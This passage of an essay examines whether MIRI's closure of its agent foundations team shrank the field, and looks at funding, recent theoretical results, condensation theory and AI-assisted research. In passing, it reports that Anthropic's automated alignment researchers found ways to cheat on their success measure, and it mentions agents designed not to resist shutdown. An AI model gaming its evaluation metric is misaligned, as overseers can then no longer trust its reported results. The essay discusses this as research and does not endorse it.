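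The other writer agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the work MIRI used to fund would probably not produce many useful results, but he did not think this applied to all of agent foundations. He was optimistic about four other lines of theory, and as far as he knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had paid attention to only one of them. He told the first writer to argue for the position instead of citing an organisation. He said that anyone who could not defend MIRI's view without appealing to MIRI should trust it far less.

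The first writer was deferring to MIRI in the sense that the argument for a self-fulfilling verdict requires. He or she repeated MIRI's reason, that the work could not produce results quickly enough, but defended it only by pointing to MIRI's record. The point about reserves is good, because an organisation that gives up its own speciality while it can still afford it probably means what it says. But the writer also made the verdict broader than it was. MIRI had closed one team, and a staff member had said that it still sponsored some alignment research. A student who heard this version might have avoided far more than agent foundations.

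The reply shows that someone could share MIRI's low opinion of its past work without deferring to MIRI. The second writer had a view of each line of research and could distinguish what MIRI had studied from what it hadn't. Neither writer said that MIRI's decision had changed where they worked or donated, so the exchange shows that there was deference to MIRI, but not that the field lost anyone because of it.

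Other evidence of this kind is scarce. None of the funders discussed earlier cited the verdict when they declined to fund agent foundations, and the researchers who left mostly gave other reasons. But funders rarely explain refusals in public, and someone who deferred to MIRI may remember the conclusion without remembering its source.

### Theory that MIRI never judged

If the verdict caused most of the damage, theory outside its scope should have fared better. The second writer's four examples are a convenient test of this because he chose them for their promise rather than for how much they had grown.

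Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different settings produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks, did best. Timaeus, founded in 2023, uses it to study how a network's internal structure forms during training. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists eight people at Timaeus, more than any agent foundations group then had. In June 2026 Timaeus's researchers helped form Resolution, then called Sequent, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described as having a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets".

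Computational mechanics, the study of the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible, also gained an organisation. Simplex began applying it to neural networks in 2024 and had two people by 2025.

The other two stayed small. Natural abstractions is Wentworth's research on which concepts different minds would tend to share. Work on incomplete preferences tries to design agents that leave some outcomes unranked, so that they have no reason to resist being switched off. The 2024 and 2025 reviews give a range of 1 to 10 people for natural abstractions, and the same range for the wider research area that includes incomplete preferences.

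The two subjects that gained organisations have direct applications to today's neural networks, which the other two mostly lack. We would expect this if large language models had changed what people wanted to study. MIRI's opinion explains the pattern less well, since its leaders had apparently paid no attention to incomplete preferences either, and that work stayed small. Four examples can't settle the question, but they do show that singular learning theory is a poor control on its own. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* even lists Timaeus under interpretability instead of theory.

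Shard theory went through a similar change. It began as a theory of how an AI's values form, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* called it "more of an empirical ML agenda". The people working on it had found experiments they wanted to run, and MIRI had not closed a shard theory team.

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which is close to MIRI's old research, might be a better comparison. MIRI was one of its funders in 2023. If other funders had been following MIRI's lead, we would expect them to leave it. Instead, its estimated staff rose from two to three and stayed there. By 2025 Arb Research listed the agenda's funders as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving.

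Those funders may have wanted slightly different work from what MIRI had paid for. According to the 2024 review, ARIA's support was indirect because it paid Kosoy to work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Even so, researchers working on a similar subject could replace MIRI's funding without persuading MIRI to change its verdict.

The neglect also extends beyond agent foundations. *PSA*, a LessWrong post of June 2026, warned that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Its authors later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative". One commenter thought a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, but agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than methods that could scale indefinitely. A verdict on one small team is unlikely to explain such a broad pattern.

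### Money returned before MIRI changed its mind

MIRI has not withdrawn its verdict, but funding for agent foundations has grown. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose sharply in 2025, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, which hired most of the researchers who had continued working in the field. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from theorists who agree "with the need to move quickly on alignment".

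MIRI gave funders no reason to stop respecting its judgement, so that respect was probably not the main reason they had stayed away. The situation changed because AI became useful for research and people with strong reputations elsewhere offered to lead the work. Resolution's founders also argued in their launch statement that experiments at AI companies were unlikely to show in advance that superintelligence would be safe. Their argument reopened the case for theory on grounds that MIRI's verdict had not addressed.

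The return of funding is better evidence about conditions in 2026 than in 2024. Some funders may have deferred to MIRI at first and later to someone else. Approval from Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, could reassure a donor who can't assess the mathematics. The recovery also came two years after the closure. In 2023, MIRI's researchers typically expected to have nine years left, so two years is a long time for a field to depend on small grants.

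### GPT-4 and the verdict

None of this evidence rules out that GPT-4 caused both the verdict and the decline, in which case the two would appear together even if nobody had listened to MIRI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its abilities shortened many people's timelines. MIRI's leaders cited GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they explained their new strategy. The same systems led students to study language models and funders to want results soon.

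The causes may also overlap. Suppose 100 mathematics students would all have entered agent foundations without GPT-4 or the verdict, and that GPT-4 alone would put off 60 of them and the verdict alone 50. If the two effects are independent, together they put off 80 students. Without the verdict, GPT-4 would still put off 60, so the verdict reduces the number who enter by 20, although 50 students could truthfully say that it would have been enough to put them off.

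The reasons students give for leaving agent foundations can understate or overstate the verdict's effect. A student who blames short timelines may have learned about them from MIRI, and one who cites MIRI might have left anyway after trying GPT-4.

The timing is weak evidence that MIRI's new strategy did not cause most of the decline. MATS had six mentors in or near agent foundations in a cohort that began around the release of ChatGPT, and two in a cohort that began a few months after the release of GPT-4. MIRI's new strategy came ten months after GPT-4, and over roughly those ten months the number of mentors fell from two to one. But these numbers are tiny, and MIRI's leaders had been expressing pessimism throughout, which may have had an effect before the new strategy.

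A cleaner test would compare LessWrong's readers with people who had heard about GPT-4 but not about MIRI, such as academic mathematicians who never read AI safety forums. If both groups lost interest in the theory of agents at the same rate, the verdict probably added little. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

GPT-4 also left open whether theory was still worth pursuing, since Resolution's founders expect rapid progress too and are hiring theorists. Someone who gave up on agent foundations because of GPT-4 had to believe that theory could not be done quickly enough, and MIRI was the best-known source of that belief. Part of GPT-4's effect may therefore have depended on MIRI's verdict.

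### The case for a large effect

The loss of MIRI as an employer is the one effect that doesn't depend on people deferring to MIRI's judgment. MIRI had been almost the only place where someone could do this research on a salary for years at a time. After the closure, even a student who completely disagreed with the verdict had one fewer place to apply.

MIRI's prestige also added to the verdict's effect. Agent foundations had been MIRI's main work for years. The organisation knew the work best and had every reason to defend it, so its negative verdict was harder to discount than a rival's criticism. MIRI also published no detailed account of its reasons, so most outsiders could only accept its judgement or ignore it.

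A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* suggests that prestige might draw newcomers to interpretability, because people copy those who seem to be doing well. Interpretability researchers have more money, more confidence and a growing group of colleagues, while the older kind of alignment researcher admits to not knowing what to do and expects "a lot of careful philosophy and math". On this account, newcomers were already inclined to choose interpretability, and MIRI then removed the most respected institution on the other side.

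A limit of 11 missing researchers still allows for a large effect, since 11 more people would have made the field almost 80% larger in 2025. The eventual loss may also be greater, because the headcount came little more than a year after the closure, and some of MIRI's own recruits had taken years to go from a first workshop to a job. Students whom the verdict turned away in 2024 might not have become researchers until 2027 or later, so their absence would barely affect the 2025 headcount.

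### The case for a small effect

The opposing argument is that the closure removed few real opportunities. MIRI promised in January 2024 to expand its research staff, but a student who wanted to enter agent foundations in the previous few years would have found almost no vacancies there.

The people best placed to defer to MIRI often continued working on agent foundations, as Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant did. Dovetail grew from about two people in 2024 to five in 2025, which the verdict should have prevented if newcomers were paying close attention to it.

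Funders also had their own doubts, and Open Philanthropy's went back to 2016. Employers wanted people who could run experiments, and language models provided plenty of such work. If MIRI had kept its team in 2024 and said nothing, a new graduate would still have found far more jobs, mentors and grants in interpretability than in agent foundations.

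## Whether the verdict was still put to the test

The argument that MIRI's verdict confirmed itself holds only if the people who could have shown it was wrong stopped working and nobody replaced them. But about fourteen people were still doing agent foundations research in 2025, and they and several outsiders have published new results since the team closed. Whether those results count against the verdict depends on what would test it.

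### Theorems, applications and deadlines

Someone who asks whether agent foundations works could be asking any of these questions.

- Does the work produce theorems? Anyone who knows the mathematics can check a proof, so even a tiny field can answer this.
- Do the theorems bear on real AI systems? A theorem about an idealised agent can be true and still be useless to an engineer. To find out, someone has to measure something in a real system or build one differently.
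- Will a usable theory arrive before it is too late? That depends on how much work remains, how many people do it, and when somebody builds smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's verdict was about whether agent foundations would finish in time. New theorems and applications are evidence about this, because a field that had produced neither in ten years would be unlikely to produce both in the next five. But they can't settle the question, since a field can make real progress every year and still finish too late.

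A field can also miss a deadline because people stop working in it, and it would then be hard to tell whether the problem was too hard or too few people had tried. No one can know that the field will succeed in time until somebody completes a theory that AI developers can use. If theorists solved half the problems on an agreed list by 2030, the other half might still take another fifty years, or the list might leave out the hardest problem.

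Beforehand, people can only compare the pace of research with a forecast. MIRI's leaders doubted that the work would yield "significant results" soon enough, but they did not say which results would count as significant. If they had named a few results in 2024 that would have changed their minds, outsiders could now check whether any had been achieved.

### Results since the team closed

These are the main results published since mid-2024.

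- **Factored space models.** Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and four co-authors published this framework in December 2024. Standard diagrams of cause and effect cope badly with a detailed description and a summary calculated from it, such as the motions of a gas's molecules and its temperature. The new framework traces each variable back to a set of independent factors. If two variables have no factors in common, they are independent, however detailed or coarse they are.
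- **Trust between agents.** Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published *Understanding Trust* in 2025. Demski's *Understanding trust project update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. The earlier one treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the later one, any action might disrupt the agent's own reasoning. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.
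- **Natural latents.** John Wentworth and David Lorell published a paper on these in 2025. A natural latent is a piece of information that accounts for everything a set of observations have in common, and that you could work out from any one of them. If two minds each find a natural latent in the same observations, each can calculate the other's from their own.
- **World models.** Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of complicated goals must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings.
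- **World models under uncertainty.** That theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see its whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and showed that the conclusion also holds for less capable agents.
- **Condensation.** Eisenstat published his theory of concepts in 2025. In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026), Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang proved that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of a broader agreement in Eisenstat's theory.

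The proof about world models also gives a way to extract the model. Suppose a lever releases a ball 70% of the time, and you want to know whether an agent has learned this. You let it choose between the goal of getting more than k balls from 100 pulls and the goal of getting k or fewer. A capable agent will choose the first goal when k is well below 70 and the second when k is well above it, so the value of k at which it switches reveals its estimate. Repeating this for other actions and outcomes shows what the agent has learned about the world.

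Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Demski and Gillen had worked at MIRI. Wentworth and Lorell developed natural latents independently of MIRI, and Richens and his colleagues worked at an AI company. Demski mentored Hsia, Rapoport and two others through AI Safety Camp in spring 2025. Cifuentes was a Dovetail fellow, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, and gave a talk on the extension a few days before the paper appeared. Dovetail had offered applicants almost exactly this problem.

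MIRI's withdrawal therefore did not end the research, and people it had never employed took up related questions. The world-model theorem is the clearest case, because one of the four problem areas in MIRI's old agenda was how an agent can model a world larger than itself. Still, former MIRI researchers wrote much of the work listed, and they had learned the subject before 2024. The results are better evidence about the experienced people who stayed than about newcomers the field may have lost.

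### A worked example: condensation

Eisenstat's theory concerns when two minds looking at the same data will arrive at the same concepts. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Then three words are drawn at random, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and either "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic carries one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each word adds another bit, for a total of four.

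You could store this information in files, each labelled with the positions of the words it concerns. Together, the files whose labels include a word must contain enough to reconstruct it. To answer a question about certain words, you have to read every file whose label includes any of them, and the fewer bits you read, the better. The table compares four ways of filing the same four bits.

| Question about | Lowest possible cost | One file for everything | One file per word | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 |
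|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

With one file for everything, as in ordinary compression, answering a question about one word requires reading twice as much as necessary. One file per word stores the topic three times. If the topic is filed only under words 2 and 3, the file for word 1 needs its own copy. Of these methods, only filing the topic under all three words keeps the reading to a minimum for every question.

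Anyone else who files this information without waste must end up with the same topic file, for three reasons.

1. A file shared by several words can hold only what each of those words reveals by itself. Otherwise a question about one word would mean reading something that the word doesn't contain.
2. The topic is the only thing that two of the words both reveal, so a shared file can't contain anything else.
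3. If the topic file's label left out a word, that word would need its own copy of the topic. A question about it and one of the others would then cost an extra bit.

Another mind might call the topics "things that eat" and "things with handles", but it would store the same information in the same place. Eisenstat proves this in general for filing systems that waste nothing. In more complicated cases, the guarantee covers each file together with all the files that have broader labels, because two minds may divide the information among those files differently.

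Real observations are rarely this clear. Suppose we replace both "dog" and "saw" with "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. One word now carries only 1.5 bits on average, because "crane" could belong to either topic, but you still have to read two bits to answer a question about it. The waste is half a bit for one word, a quarter for two and an eighth for three, because with each added word it is less likely that all of them are "crane". So the filing is wasteful for questions about a single observation but nearly perfect for questions about many.

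Eisenstat has been working on definitions that allow for this. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he considers a collection of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice, so it reveals little alone, but enough of them together reveal each die's bias. He writes that the theory needs examples that are less artificial. He also sees reasons to think that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, won't satisfy his current definition.

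Condensation has produced a theorem about when concepts are more than one mind's arbitrary choice. It is still unclear whether neural networks organise information in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. In *Condensation*, Demski also writes that the theory ignores how much computation is needed and that a perfect filing system does not always exist. Agreement about concepts would also be only part of alignment, because an AI system could understand exactly what people mean by "harm" and not care about avoiding it.

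Kirchner made a first attempt to connect the theory to real systems by scoring several methods of extracting concepts from language models. On the openings of children's stories, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, did better than a standard statistical method, and both did better than random directions. This held for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and for an even smaller one. On a task where the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, the statistical method did best. No method found anything useful in random passages from the web, possibly because the experiment tied concepts to fixed positions in the text.

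These experiments show that the score can distinguish good methods from bad ones, but they don't test Eisenstat's main claim. Testing it would mean extracting concepts twice, independently, and checking whether the two sets agree. Kirchner suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points, and thought this could be fairly simple.

### Years of theory and little use

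No AI company appears to build its systems differently because of agent foundations. Even Resolution, which employs much of the field, writes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how the largest neural networks work. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and described many of its ideas as foundational to discussions of agency in AI. But researchers can discuss an idea for years without anyone using it to make a system safer.

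A reader dissatisfied with every explanation of agent foundations on LessWrong wrote a long reply to Alex Altair's essay on why the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Altair had written that he could hardly think how experiments would be relevant to his work. The critic answered that humans and present-day AI systems are both somewhat agent-like and can be studied, and that a theory that explains neither probably won't apply to the first dangerous AI. The critic added that elegant mathematics often looks promising because people remember the few cases that turned out to be useful, and noted that Wentworth had tried and failed to turn his theory into a practical product.

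Altair replied that he intended to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems but did not yet have a theory to test. After a little over three years, he would not be surprised if developing one took a few more. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the work can never be tested, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about time. Another reader offered a prediction that had come true, which was that language models without special training would be reasonably good at predicting sequences generated by random computer programs. The reader conceded that the link to agent foundations was very loose.

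*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) describes the field's goal as so remote that no progress seems to bring it nearer, but objects that people have given up without showing that the goal is impossible. Immanuel Kant tried to list every possible kind of proof of God's existence and show that none could work. The essay proposes something similar for theories of agency, which would either rule them out or uncover approaches that nobody has tried. The draft is unfinished and so far only suggests the refutation.

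Defenders reply that critics should judge the results against the amount of work that went into them. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a very small group had done the best agent foundations work of the previous decade. Fourteen people working from mid-2024 to mid-2026 would put in about 28 researcher-years, roughly the time seven doctoral students spend on their degrees. For that much work, the results listed above look respectable, though Richens and his colleagues were not among the fourteen.

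This is a good answer to the claim that the researchers were unproductive, but not to MIRI's claim that they were too slow. If the field needs another thousand researcher-years, fourteen people will take about 71 years, however talented they are. Defenders need to show that much less work remains, that more people will join, or that each person can do far more.

### Whether AI can replace the missing people

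Demski and Resolution both expect AI to help with that last possibility. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the change to summer 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too unreliable began trying them. Resolution points to a more impressive result from 2026, in which AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been a famous open problem in geometry.

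By August 2026, OpenAI had used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that each cost under $2,000 to solve and that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had attempted without success. Demski said that in his own research with Claude 4.8, a model released in 2026, he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a way he had not been able to before.

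How much this helps depends on how theorists spend their time. Suppose they spend half of it choosing questions and definitions and half proving theorems. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, each theorist gets through about 1.8 times as much work, and fourteen people can do the work of about 25, which is roughly how many researchers the field might have had by autumn 2025 if MIRI had kept its team. But if choosing questions and definitions takes 80% of the time, each theorist gets through only about 1.2 times as much work, fourteen people do the work of about 17, and even instant proofs would raise the multiple only to 1.25.

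The work on trust suggests that the second case may be closer to the truth, since the hard part of that work was finding the right assumptions. But faster proofs can make it easier to choose definitions, because a theorist who can learn in an afternoon that a definition leads nowhere will try more of them. AI also reduces the work of running experiments, and Claude wrote most of the code for Kirchner's.

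AFFINE's organisers expect AI to answer more of the well-specified questions, but they think this will not fill the gaps in people's understanding of alignment, and they expect finding the right questions to remain the bottleneck. They also argue that it is very hard to judge intellectual work you could not do yourself. If they are right, a field that relies on AI would still need people who understand the problem deeply, and such people take years to train.

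Evidence from outside agent foundations partly supports them. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) discusses First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians put to AI systems. The mathematicians stressed that most research consists of working out what the question is. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test, which gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and the agents were given their questions, so the test did not measure whether they could find good ones.

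AI has done better at alignment research when success is easy to measure. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had automated researchers work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The automated researchers made progress even in directions where Anthropic's staff had expected them to fail, but they also found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure of success. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical when results can be graded, and that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

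*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends this to ten known kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. It included a comparison with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the relevant problem. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Agent foundations is an extreme example of such research, since there is no agreed way to score a definition of agency.

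A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the assumptions describe the AI systems people are worried about. Resolution's founders expect some mistakes of judgement to be very hard to catch, and cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, for a fuller account of the danger. Demski is working on a version of the same problem with his students at MATS. He uses one idealised reasoner to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress by AI, then asks when the first should trust the second. An answer would already be useful to theorists who want to hand their work to AI.

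AI systems may eventually learn to choose good questions as well. Resolution plans to give experienced researchers many chances to exercise that judgement, and to collect data that models can learn it from. If this works soon, the shortage of trained people will matter much less. But an AI system that can decide for itself which theory is worth developing may be close to the systems the theory is supposed to make safe, and researchers might then have very little time to use the theory.
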